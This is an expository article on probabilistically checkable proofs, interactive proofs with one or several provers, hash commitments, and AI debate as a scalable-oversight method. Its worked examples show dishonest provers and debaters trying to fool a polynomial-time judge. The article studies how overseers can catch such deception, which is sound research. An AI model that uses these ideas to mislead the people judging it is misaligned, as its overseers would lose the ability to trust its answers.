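But the proof grows very quickly with the number of variables, n, because T has 2ⁿ places and U has 2 to the power n². The 3-bit certificate for φ becomes a manageable 520 bits, but for 300 variables U would need about 10²⁷⁰⁹³ places. Picking one of them at random would take 90,000 coin tosses, so the judge would again do better to read the 300-bit assignment.

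### Making the proof shorter

Polynomials give a much shorter code. Sudan describes a construction over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a table of a polynomial's values is redundant, like a Hadamard codeword. Polynomials in several variables have a similar property.

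For an assignment to 65,536 variables, Sudan's sizes give a polynomial in four variables over a field with 256 elements. Its table has 256⁴ entries, about 4.3 billion, which is the square of 65,536. The Hadamard table T would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ entries. Two different polynomials of the permitted degree agree on at most a quarter of the entries.

In place of the linearity test, the judge picks a random line through the table and checks that the 256 values on it fit a low-degree polynomial in one variable. To find the value at a particular point, the judge reads a random line through that point and relies on the value only if the whole line fits such a polynomial. The formula also becomes a polynomial, which Sudan combines with the encoded assignment to build a chain of further polynomials. The last one is zero everywhere exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. The judge tests each step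 of the chain at a random point.

This proof has polynomial length, but the number of reads still grows as a power of log n. Arora and Safra's main new idea, composition, reduces that number. After flipping its coins, the judge would normally read the chosen values and run a short computation on them. The claim that these values would make the judge accept is much smaller than the original claim, and a PCP can prove it too. The prover therefore adds a PCP of this smaller claim for every possible outcome of the coin flips, and the judge samples the PCP for the actual outcome instead of reading the values. After another round of composition, the remaining claims are so small that the prover can use the Hadamard construction for them without making the proof too long.

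An ordinary PCP guarantees only that some acceptable values exist. The inner proofs must also guarantee that the values written in the outer proof are close to acceptable ones, because otherwise the prover could prove each small claim about different values. Trevisan describes proofs with this guarantee, called PCPs of proximity.

Dinur (2005) proved the theorem a different way in *The PCP theorem by gap amplification*. She starts with n constraints, each on two variables. If the constraints cannot all hold, every assignment violates at least one, or 1/n of the total. Each round of her method doubles this share, until it reaches a fixed constant, and increases the system's size by at most a constant factor. Six doublings raise a share of one in 1,000 to 6.4%.

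Each round treats the variables as points in a network and the constraints as links between them. In the new system, each point has a label that gives values for itself and all the points within a few steps. Each new constraint follows a short walk through the network and checks the old constraints along it, so one violated old constraint causes many new ones to fail. This works if the network is an expander, meaning that every part of it has many links to the rest. The new labels are longer than the old ones, so a composition step shortens them again.

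About log₂ n doublings of the gap are enough, and each multiplies the size by a constant, so the final size is polynomial in n. Dinur also applied the method to a short PCP that already had a fairly large gap and so needed far fewer doublings. This gave a proof of length n times a power of log n, still with a constant number of queries.

### Three bits, and the shortest known proofs

Three is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still accept every true claim, a property called perfect completeness. *Approximating Satisfiable Satisfiability Problems* points out that two bits are too few, assuming that P and NP differ. Each outcome of the coin tosses would place a condition on two bits of the proof, and a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether all the conditions can hold together. The formula φ is a list of such conditions, with two variables per clause, which is why choosing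 a value for x soon settled everything else.

Håstad's judge reads three bits and checks only whether their sum modulo 2 has the required value. For any ε > 0, there is a judge of this kind who

- accepts a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε, given the right proof, and
- accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε, whatever the proof.

These figures are almost the best possible for this kind of check. A random string satisfies each equation with probability 1/2, so some string always satisfies at least half of them. If the judge always accepted true claims, the ordinary method for solving linear equations would decide every NP problem in polynomial time. Ten rounds take 30 reads and reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to about 1/1,000 when ε is small, but they may raise the chance of rejecting a true claim to 10ε.

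*Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (Bafna, Minzer and Vyas, 2024) gets the error below any chosen constant with two queries and perfect completeness. Each query reads a symbol from a larger alphabet rather than a single bit, so the limit on two-bit judges does not apply. The proofs have length n(log n)ᶜ, where c depends on the error. Dinur's method had reached a similar length, but on its own it cannot push the error of a two-query judge below 1/2.

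According to Park and Fan (2026, *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*), the shortest known constant-query PCPs have length T times a power of log T, where T is the number of steps needed to check the certificate. No one has yet found one whose length is proportional to T.

A constant number of queries can be very large. Park and Fan's construction uses Dinur's amplification and makes at least 10¹³ queries. Sampling such a proof would save the judge reading only if the certificate were longer than a terabyte.

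### Meaning as the nearest codeword

Under the usual rule for satisfiability, every string of the right length is an assignment, whether or not it satisfies the formula, but with a PCP most strings do not encode an assignment. Of the 256 possible eight-bit tables, only eight are Hadamard codewords. Each codeword has eight neighbours that differ from it in one place. These groups of nine do not overlap, because any two codewords differ in four places. So 72 tables are within one place of a codeword, and each of the other 184 fails the linearity test with probability at least 1/4.

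The judge treats each of the 72 tables as a copy, possibly damaged, of the nearest codeword. So the table 01011011 counts as the assignment (1,0,1), even if the prover typed it at random or was trying to encode (0,1,0). Sudan similarly observes that a good PCP as a whole keeps its "meaning" and still proves the claim if someone changes a small random share of its bits. A proof of a false claim must either be far from every codeword or be close to the codeword of an assignment that violates the formula, and the judge has a test for each case.

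The judge of a PCP depends on a chosen code, as the judge of an NP certificate depends on the rule R. The judge does not have to assume that the prover has followed the code, because the tests check this by reading a few bits, with a known probability of error.

The judge also doesn't have to find out which assignment the string encodes. Goldwasser contrasts checking a PCP with decoding a codeword, because a decoder has to recover the message, while the judge only has to establish that a valid one exists. For a formula with a million variables, a few thousand reads of a Hadamard proof can make the judge almost certain that the formula is satisfiable, but they are far too few to recover an assignment.

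Park and Fan take this much further. Anyone who reads at most b bits of one of their PCPs learns only that the claim is true, in the sense that a program that has never seen a certificate can answer the reader's queries as they arrive, with exactly the same probabilities as the bits of a real proof. The prover chooses b in advance, and a larger b requires a longer proof. Their paper is a preprint, and they developed the proofs in it with extensive AI assistance and checked them themselves.

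The bits count as evidence because they come from a string that was already complete when the judge chose where to look. The result is surprising if one thinks of the bits themselves as the evidence, because a program without a certificate could supply equally convincing ones once it knew the judge's questions, though it cannot write all its answers down before then.

### A proof fixed in advance

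Arora and Safra build this condition into their definition by modeling the proof as an oracle. An oracle's replies, unlike a prover's, cannot depend on what else the judge has asked.

The unsatisfiable formula ψ shows what goes wrong if the judge names a random clause before the prover writes down the values of its variables. If the judge names "x or y", the prover sends x = 1 and y = 1. If the judge names "not y or not z", the prover sends y = 0 and z = 0. Each clause can be satisfied on its own, so the prover passes every check. A prover who could predict the judge's coin flips would do equally well by writing suitable bits in the places the judge was going to read.

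The judge can avoid this problem by receiving the whole proof before tossing any coins. The judge does not have to read all of it, but someone has to store it. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model of debate, the judge likewise reads a few bits of a finished transcript. A judge who questions a live prover needs other safeguards, because the prover can adapt each answer to the questions so far.

### A claim that can be re-encoded

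A PCP also requires the claim to be an explicit computation. The Hadamard construction turns the formula's clauses into equations, and Sudan's construction turns them into polynomials. The same constructions work for other NP problems because satisfiability is NP-complete.

This covers much of mathematics. Sudan notes that for any system of logic, a polynomial-time translation turns "this theorem has a proof of length at most n" into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a proof exists. In principle, someone could rewrite a long Lean proof as a PCP, and a judge could check it by sampling, though the judge would still have to read the formal statement. A proof in ordinary prose would need formalising first.

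The judge doesn't even have to read the whole claim if it is written in an error-correcting code. Arora and Safra report that László Babai and colleagues had earlier used such an encoding to cut the judge's running time to a power of log n. The encoding doesn't help with the question of meaning, because the judge then needs some assurance that the encoded claim is the one at issue.

None of these constructions works if the checking rule contains a step that nobody can write out. Arora and Safra call their result "non-relativizing" in the abstract of their 1992 conference paper, *Probabilistic checking of proofs; A new characterization of NP*. A theorem relativises if it remains true when all parties have access to the same arbitrary oracle. An oracle gives answers, but it has no clauses or gates that a prover could turn into equations. A person's judgement about whether to interview Eve has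 none either.

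## Interactive proofs with one prover or several

In an interactive proof, the judge questions a prover instead of reading a fixed string, then accepts or rejects the claim. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed the model in the mid-1980s, and László Babai independently proposed a variant.

In *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) give the prover unlimited computing power and the judge polynomial time and random coin flips. If the claim is true, some prover must be able to convince the judge with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, no prover may succeed with probability above 1/3. The judge can make both errors as small as desired by repeating the conversation and taking a majority vote. The coin flips are essential because without them the prover could work out every question beforehand and send the whole conversation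 as one string, which would be an ordinary NP certificate.

### Colours named on demand

A three-colouring of a graph gives each node one of three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Such a colouring is an NP certificate that the graph is three-colourable. The smallest graph that has no three-colouring consists of four nodes, A, B, C and D, with an edge between every pair, making six edges. With only three colours, two of the nodes must share a colour, and an edge joins them.

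Suppose a dishonest prover claims to have a three-colouring of this graph and writes down a colour for each vertex. The judge picks an edge at random and reads the colours at its two ends. At least one edge in six has the same colour at both ends, so the judge catches the prover with probability at least 1/6 on each check. After 26 checks, the prover's chance of going undetected is below 1%.

Suppose the judge asks a live prover the same questions. The prover answers "red and green" for the edge BC and "blue and green" for BD. Every answer names two different colours, so the prover passes every check, even though B is red in the first answer and blue in the second. A judge who takes notes would spot this contradiction, but a prover who also takes notes would avoid it for as long as possible. In a graph with a million nodes, a judge who asks about a few random edges will hardly ever meet the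 same node twice.

### Turning φ into a polynomial

One remedy is to ask the prover about polynomials instead of separate bits. The prover can still adapt its answers, but after one false answer, it is very hard to answer the next question truthfully.

Thaler, in *Modern Verifiable Computation*, gives the rules for turning a formula into a polynomial. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. When a and b are 0 or 1, the results agree with ordinary logic. The clauses of φ = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) become

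- x + y − xy,
- 1 − x + xz, and
- 1 − yz.

Their product, p(x, y, z), is 1 at the two satisfying assignments and 0 at the other six. The claim that φ has exactly two satisfying assignments therefore means that the eight values of p add up to 2.

The polynomial also has values at points that are not assignments, such as (5, 10, 3), and these points let the judge catch a false claim. To keep the numbers small, all arithmetic takes place in a field of 101 elements, the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each result is replaced by its remainder on division by 101, so −19 becomes 82.

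### The sum-check protocol

The judge wants to confirm the sum without adding up all its terms. The protocol removes one variable per round:

1. The prover sends a polynomial g(X) of degree at most 2, which is supposed to be the sum of p(X, y, z) over the four choices of y and z.
2. The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total, then picks a random number r from the field and sends it to the prover.
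3. The prover must now defend a smaller claim, that the sum of p(r, y, z) over y and z is g(r). The parties treat y and then z in the same way.
4. When no variables are left, the judge computes the value of p at the three random numbers and compares it with the last value the prover has to defend.

For the honest first message, the prover adds four terms:

| y, z | p(X, y, z) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | X − X² |
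| 0, 1 | X |
| 1, 0 | 1 − X |
| 1, 1 | 0 |

The total is 1 + X − X². It equals 1 at both X = 0 and X = 1, because φ has one satisfying assignment for each value of x, so the sum over the two points is 2.

A prover who claims that φ has three satisfying assignments cannot send this polynomial, because the judge would see that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. The prover could instead send 1 + X², which has the values 1 and 2 at those points. But two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points. These two agree only at 0 and 51, so for the other 99 choices of r, the prover is left with a false claim about a smaller sum.

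Here is one run in which the judge picks 5, 10 and 3, with the honest prover's messages beside those of a dishonest one:

| Round | Total to defend: honest, dishonest | Honest message | Dishonest message | Random number | New value: honest, dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1 + X − X² | 1 + X² | 5 | 82, 26 |
| 2 | 82, 26 | 86 + 7Y + 4Y² | 86 + 52Y + 4Y² | 10 | 51, 97 |
| 3 | 51, 97 | 39 + 41Z + 33Z² | 39 + 87Z + 33Z² | 3 | 55, 92 |

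Both provers pass the judge's check in every round. At the end, the judge computes p(5, 10, 3), which is 55, and rejects the dishonest prover's claimed value of 92.

The dishonest prover passes only if a random number is a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one. The remaining claim is then true, and the prover can defend it honestly. Such agreement has probability at most 2/101 in each of the three rounds, so the total error is at most 6/101, or about 6%. An honest prover with a true claim always passes.

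Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* describes the principle behind the original protocol, which Lund and colleagues designed for the permanent, a relative of the determinant of a matrix. A prover who lies about a large matrix has to keep lying about smaller ones, down to a matrix with a single entry, which the judge can check. Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, then adapted the protocol to count the satisfying assignments of a formula.

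The method also works for much larger formulas, such as one with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses, each with three different variables. The field should have more than 2³⁰⁰ elements so that different counts always leave different remainders. The degrees in the separate variables add up to at most 3,000, so the error is at most 3,000/2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The judge reads about a million bits from the prover, while the truth table has 2³⁰⁰ rows. The claimed count can also be zero, so a prover can convince a judge that a formula is unsatisfiable, even though nobody knows of short certificates for such claims.

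In the first round, by contrast, the prover has to add up 2²⁹⁹ values of the polynomial for each point it evaluates. Thaler lists as an open problem whether unsatisfiability has an interactive proof whose prover does not have to solve problems as hard as exact counting.

For easier computations, the prover's work can be modest. Thaler reports a test that counted the distinct items in a data set of size 2²⁰. Running the computation directly took 1.88 seconds. The prover needed 17.2 seconds with a protocol from 2013, compared with 56.6 minutes with one from the year before. The judge needed 0.03 seconds and received about 41 kilobytes over 236 rounds.

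### When the coins fall

The polynomial 1 + X − X² counts as evidence only because the prover sends it before the judge picks a random number. If the prover knew the judge would pick 51, it could send 1 + X², answer honestly from then on, and win with a false claim.

For the same reason, a transcript of the conversation is not evidence for someone who was not there. Anyone can write a transcript in which the first "random" number is 51 and every check succeeds. A later reader would have to trust that the judge really tossed the coins, and only after each message arrived. Lund and colleagues contrast such conversations with "publishable proofs", which a prover writes down once and a judge can check years later with new coin tosses.

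A fixed number of rounds probably can't replace the long conversation. Lund and colleagues point out that if every coNP problem had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is an infinite series of classes, starting with P, NP and coNP, and most theorists expect the classes to keep getting larger.

### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that it equals PSPACE.

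One direction, that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, is fairly easy to prove. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and work out the best chance any prover has of convincing the judge.

The proof of the other direction extends the sum-check protocol to claims that mix "for every" with "there is". "There is" becomes a sum over 0 and 1, and "for every" becomes a product over the same values. For the claim that for every x there are y and z that satisfy φ, the sum over y and z is 1 + X − X², as before. Its values at 0 and 1 are both 1, so their product is 1, which is not zero, and the claim is true. The claim that some y and z satisfy φ for every x is false. Here the prover takes the product over x first, and p(0, y, z) × p(1, y, z) is 0 for all four pairs y, z, so the sum is 0.

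Unlike a sum, each product can double the degree in the remaining variables, so after 150 products a single message could have more coefficients than the judge could read. Shamir kept the degree low with dummy variables, and Alexander Shen later found a simpler method. Since X² = X when X is 0 or 1, the parties can replace higher powers of a variable with the variable itself, as long as the judge checks each replacement with another random point.

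The theorem was a surprise because, as Lund and colleagues recall, theorists generally thought that interaction added little to NP. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle relative to which some coNP problems have no interactive proofs, but the theorem's algebraic proof does not relativise, so the oracle result does not rule it out. Babai describes how quickly opinion changed. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan announced by e-mail that the permanent had an interactive proof with several provers. By 11 December a group in Chicago had one with a single prover, and their e-mail two days later started a race to extend the result to PSPACE. Babai suspects that more than a dozen people took part.

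### Sealing the answers in advance

Cryptography offers a more direct way to stop the prover from changing its colours. The prover first commits to the colour of every node, as if handing the judge each colour in a sealed envelope. The judge then names an edge, and the prover opens the envelopes for its two endpoints. As long as the prover can't open an envelope that holds "red" to show "green", the judge is in effect checking a written colouring. Jin remarks that for this to hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, the commitments must be perfectly binding.

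In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how a prover can send the judge a short commitment instead of a whole PCP. The prover writes out the PCP and applies a hash function, which turns a long string into a short one, to the entries in pairs. It then hashes the results in pairs, and so on, until one short string is left, which it sends to the judge as the commitment. When the judge asks for an entry, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash from each round of pairing, and the judge recomputes the final string to check that it matches the commitment. If a PCP has 2³² entries and the hashes are 256 bits long, opening one entry takes 32 hashes, or about a kilobyte. Silvio Micali later removed the need for a conversation by having the prover hash the commitment and use the result in place of the judge's coins, so the whole exchange becomes one string that anybody can check.

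Committing to a proof with a hash makes soundness depend on the extra assumption that no feasible prover can find two different proofs with the same hash. Many such pairs must exist, because there are far more proofs than 256-bit strings. A prover with unlimited computing power could find one and then open an entry as either 0 or 1. Nobody has proved that any hash function prevents feasible provers from finding such a pair, so complexity theorists call these systems "arguments" instead of proofs.

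Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, think that relying on cryptography may be getting riskier. They cite recent results found by AI, still under review, that would, if correct, refute a standard conjecture about how long satisfiability takes to solve. A further result builds on these to attack the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem widely used in cryptography. These results do not themselves break hash functions, but they show why a judge may prefer a guarantee that does not depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. The paper's proposal avoids cryptography by rewinding the prover to an earlier state between questions.

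### Two provers who cannot talk to each other

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Avi Wigderson proposed another way to avoid a cryptographic assumption, this time for proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true. *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* explains that such proofs require the assumption when there is only one prover. They replaced it with several provers who cannot communicate.

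The colouring example shows how separation helps. The judge puts two provers in separate rooms and tosses a coin to choose one of two tests:

- Same node: the judge asks both provers for the colour of one random node, and rejects if their answers differ.
- Same edge: the judge picks a random edge, asks each prover for the colour at one end, and rejects if the answers are the same.

*Practical Relativistic Zero-Knowledge for NP* credits this protocol to Richard Cleve, Peter Høyer, Ben Toner and John Watrous. In both tests, each prover receives the name of one random node in the four-node graph, so neither prover can tell which test is under way.

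A prover's answer can depend only on the node in its question and on what the two provers agreed beforehand, so each prover's strategy is a complete colouring. If the two colourings are identical, at least one edge in six is bad, and the judge rejects with probability at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. If they differ at any node, the same-node test finds the difference with probability at least 1/4, and the judge rejects with probability at least 1/8. Either way, the judge rejects with probability at least 1/12, so 53 rounds reduce the provers' chance of success to below 1%. The provers can talk between rounds, because the bound holds for each round whatever they said before it.

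The guarantee holds only if the provers cannot communicate between rooms during a round. With a hidden radio, they could choose two different colours every time, as the single live prover did. Shared quantum entanglement does not let them send messages, but it can let them coordinate their answers better than any pair of fixed colourings would allow. For some graphs, entangled provers can always pass a colouring test of this kind even though the graph has no valid colouring with the allowed number of colours.

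### MIP = NEXP, and the link to written proofs

MIP is the class of problems with interactive proofs involving several provers who cannot communicate with each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that MIP equals NEXP (also written NEXPTIME), where certificates can be exponentially long, and that two provers are enough.

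This is the same class that a judge can reach with a PCP of exponential length, because two separate provers can do the work of a written proof. Suppose a judge would read three bits of a PCP and accept a false claim with probability at most 1/2. The judge instead asks the first prover for all three bits, then picks one of the three positions at random and asks the second prover for that bit alone. The second prover sees only one position, so its answers form a fixed string, which is a written proof in all but name. The first prover has two ways to cheat:

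- It can stick to the second prover's string, but the judge then accepts with probability at most 1/2, as with any written proof of a false claim.
- It can depart from the string in at least one of the three bits, but the judge then notices with probability at least 1/3.

Even the best mixture of the two succeeds with probability at most 5/6, and repetition makes this probability as small as the judge wants. *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems* likewise describes the second prover's role as only to verify that the answers do not depend on earlier questions.

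A written proof can also replace the provers. It lists each prover's reply to every possible series of questions. The list is exponentially long, but the judge looks up only the entries it needs.

Babai and colleagues proved the theorem by combining separation with algebra. They encode an exponentially long certificate as a polynomial's table of values. After testing the table at random places, the judge uses the sum-check protocol to confirm that the certificate meets exponentially many conditions at once. The last step of the sum-check requires a value that depends on the certificate, which the judge cannot compute alone, so the judge looks it up in the table. Later work scaled these ideas down to NP and led to the PCP theorem.

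Babai and colleagues attribute the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to a single prover's ability to adapt its answers, which a table lacks. Their theorem also proves that some problems no polynomial-time algorithm can solve have efficient interactive proofs, since NEXP is known to be larger than both P and NP. IP = PSPACE does not prove this, because nobody has shown that PSPACE is larger than P. Babai and colleagues caution that a polynomial-time judge that flips coins might still be able to solve every problem in NEXP unaided, since nobody has ruled this out.

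All of these theorems allow every prover to be dishonest. In Guan and colleagues' definition, the provers can agree on a strategy beforehand, and soundness must hold against every possible group of cheating provers. The provers all win if the judge accepts, so the second prover in the colouring test has no reason to expose the first. It helps the judge only because it does not know what the first prover has said. McCauley and Singh contrast such cooperating provers with those in refereed games, who compete with each other. Thaler compares the two arrangements for a customer who hands a computation to several cloud companies. A refereed game works if at least one company is honest, whereas a multi-prover proof works even if all of them are dishonest, as long as they cannot communicate.

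## Debate between two provers who contradict each other

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a judge. Their debate game has five rules:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each of them states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who has won.
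5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever improves one debater's chance of winning reduces the other's.

The rules don't force either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer. A human judge needs an instruction, such as "pick the debater who said the most useful true thing". After training, users can take the answer from step 2 and skip the debate.

Choosing where to go on holiday shows what the opponent adds. When Alice answers "Alaska", Bob can reply "Bali". If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice wins a debate of this length only by naming the best one, because Bob would otherwise name a better one. In a longer debate, she might object that a passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob might answer that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If she switches to Hawaii instead of objecting, she loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The debate ends when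 a debater has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure earlier, since the judge may not have thought of the passport.

### From one statement to polynomially many

Suppose the polynomial-time algorithm H again stands in for the judge, Alice argues for "yes", Bob argues for "no", and both play perfectly. The number of statements then determines which problems they can settle:

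- One statement: Alice writes x and wins if H accepts it. This is the single-agent formula ∃x. H(q, x), which gives NP.
- Two statements: Bob reads x and replies with y. Alice can win exactly when ∃x∀y. H(q, x, y), "there is an x that H accepts whatever y is". This gives a class called Σ₂P.
- A fixed number n of statements: "there is" and "for all" alternate n times, which gives ΣₙP, the n-th level of the polynomial hierarchy.
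- Polynomially many statements: the class is PSPACE.

If Bob speaks first, the formulas begin with "for all", and a single statement gives coNP.

*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) traces the polynomial hierarchy to Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer, who in 1972 considered the problem of deciding whether a formula is the shortest of all those equivalent to it. Neither this problem nor its opposite seems to be in NP, but a debate of two statements settles it. Bob offers a shorter formula that he claims is equivalent, and Alice tries to name an assignment on which the two formulas differ.

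For example, φ = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) mentions variables six times. If Bob offers "x and not y and z", which mentions variables only three times, Alice answers with (0,1,0), which satisfies φ but not Bob's formula. Changing any one variable from 0 to 1 can turn φ from false to true or from true to false, depending on the other two, so an equivalent formula built from "and", "or" and "not" must mention each variable at least twice. Alice therefore has an answer to every shorter formula of this kind.

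### A debate about φ

The claim ∃x∀y∃z φ means that there is an x such that, for every y, some z makes φ true. To debate it, Alice chooses x, then Bob chooses y, then Alice chooses z, and the judge checks whether φ is true for these values. Goldberg (2022) calls this the formula game in lecture slides on *Computational Complexity* and names the players ∃ and ∀.

The claim is false, and Bob can always win by copying Alice's x:

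| Alice's x | Bob's y | Alice's z | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | x or y |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | not x or z |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | not y or not z |

The claim that for every x there are y and z that satisfy φ is true, so Alice has a winning reply to whichever x Bob chooses.

Suppose Alice opens the original debate with x = 1 and Bob carelessly replies y = 0. Alice then chooses z = 1, which makes the transcript 101. This satisfies φ, so the judge accepts a false claim. The string 101 is a valid certificate that φ is satisfiable, whoever wrote it, but as a debate transcript it supports Alice's claim only if Bob had no better move than y = 0. The judge cannot tell from the string whether he did.

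### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues describe a debate about how many primes there are up to some limit. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob points to a half where he says her count is wrong. She then splits the count for that half in the same way, and so on.

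| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and then tests a single number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses.

Alice could not have removed the error however she split the total, because if two counts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong. If she had claimed six and split it correctly each time, Bob would have found only true counts, and she would have won.

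For the numbers up to 2³⁰⁰, the debate takes 300 splits and still only one primality test. The best algorithm for counting primes that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps, or about 10⁴⁵.

A judge without Bob could pick a half at random each time, but would reach the number 15 with probability only 1/16. With 300 splits, the probability of finding a single false entry would be 1 in 2³⁰⁰. The sum-check protocol solves this problem with polynomials, because a false polynomial is wrong at almost every point and a random check is very likely to catch it. In a debate, Bob knows which half is wrong, so he picks that half for the judge.

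To know this, Bob needs the true counts, so he must be able to do much the same work as Alice. He also has to use them correctly at every split. If he points to 1–8 at the first split, Alice can defend her true count of four to the end, and the judge will accept that there are seven primes. Alice needs the same care when she is right, because Bob can win a debate about a correct total if she makes one mistake in splitting it.

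### Why polynomially many turns give PSPACE

The same halving works for any computation that uses limited memory. *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) uses it to prove a theorem about machines, and the proof also works as a debate.

Suppose 300 bits fully describe a machine at one moment, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible descriptions. A deterministic machine that repeats a description will loop forever, so a run that stops must do so within 2³⁰⁰ steps. Alice claims that a run ends in "yes" and writes down the machine's description at the halfway point. Bob says which half of the run contains an error, Alice describes the middle of that half, and they continue. After 300 halvings, one step is left, and the judge checks it. Alice has written 90,000 bits about a run that may have taken 10⁹⁰ steps. In general, the length of the debate grows as the square of the memory, so every PSPACE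 problem has a debate of polynomial length.

As with interactive proofs, a machine with polynomial memory can work out the result, so debate cannot decide anything beyond PSPACE. The machine works backwards from the judge's verdicts. On Alice's turn, she can win if at least one of her moves leads to a win for her, and on Bob's turn, she can win only if all of his moves do. Together, the two arguments prove that DEBATE = PSPACE.

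The limit on turns is essential. Fortnow gives the example of checkers on an N × N board. If the number of turns is polynomial in N, deciding who can win is a PSPACE problem. The ordinary rules set no such limit, and J. M. Robson showed in 1984 that without one the problem is as hard as any in EXP.

A debate may also be too short for its question. Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice could then argue that nobody can settle the question in, say, 100 moves. The debaters would continue, with Alice trying to delay the end and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim.

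Halving also requires each step to have only one correct outcome. If a simulation involves coin tosses, Alice can choose how they fall. She could claim 300 heads in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁰, but Bob could not point to a wrong toss because heads is plausible on each one. Fixing the random numbers as part of the question restores the theorem. However, Irving and colleagues doubt that real agents could learn to play the resulting game, and they leave finding a more natural one as an open problem.

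### Alternating machines and refereed games

The mathematics of debate is much older than the proposal to use debate to train AI systems. A nondeterministic machine, the kind used to define NP, accepts if at least one of its runs accepts. Chandra and colleagues added steps at which every continuation must lead to acceptance, and called a machine that mixes both kinds of step "alternating". They showed that alternating machines decide exactly the problems in PSPACE when limited to polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP when limited to polynomial memory.

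Alternation is only a definition of when a machine accepts, and it involves no actual players. Fortnow explains it as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time judge then names the winner. Irving and colleagues analyse this game. Their new idea was to train the players and make a person the judge.

Debate also descends from refereed games, which Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, trace to Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz. In these games, a judge with random coins exchanges private messages with each of two provers, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". But in a debate, as formally defined in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), everyone can read every message.

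A judge can decide more problems by questioning the provers privately. Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that the judge in a refereed game can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE with one round of private questions and answers, and exactly those in EXP with polynomially many rounds. In a public debate without coin tosses, a judge who hears one statement from each side can decide only problems in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

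The reason is similar to the one for putting provers in separate rooms. In a public debate, Bob can adapt his reply to everything Alice has said, so a machine can evaluate each line of play separately. If he cannot see her messages, he must give the same reply in every situation that looks the same to him, so the lines of play depend on each other and a machine can no longer evaluate them one by one. But the proof that refereed games reach EXP needs polynomials again. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* explains that this proof builds on the same technique as the proof that IP = PSPACE.

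### One class, two sets of assumptions

IP = PSPACE and DEBATE = PSPACE concern the same problems, and both judges run in polynomial time. They differ in what else the judge needs:

| | One prover (IP) | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Random coins | Needed | Not needed |
| Form of the claim | Rewritten as polynomials | Left as it is |
| Chance of a wrong verdict | Small | None, if the debater who is right plays perfectly |
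| A false claim that nobody opposes | Judge very probably rejects it | Judge may accept it |

Kol and Raz state the condition on the provers openly: one of them, and the judge need not know which, always follows the protocol.

Assuming that one of the two competing provers is honest also has a benefit, because the judge then very probably gets the right answer, whatever the dishonest one does. In Kol and Raz's definition for a single prover, the judge ends with either the right answer or the finding that the prover has cheated, so a dishonest prover can leave the judge with no answer.

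Competing provers can also shorten the exchange. For a circuit with s logic gates in d layers, the single-prover protocol that Kol and Raz build on takes about d rounds times a power of log s. With competing provers, one round is enough, with a similar amount of communication. A few more rounds reduce the communication to a power of log s, however many layers the circuit has.

### What a statement commits its maker to

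Debate treats yes and no symmetrically, unlike an NP certificate, which can support only a yes. Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, one debater has a winning strategy exactly when the other does not, whatever procedure the judge follows.

A faulty procedure still produces a winner, but it may settle a different question from the one intended. Suppose the judge of the prime-counting debate forgets to check the additions. Alice can then claim seven primes, split them into counts of four and two, and win because both counts are correct. The same split would let her win with any other total.

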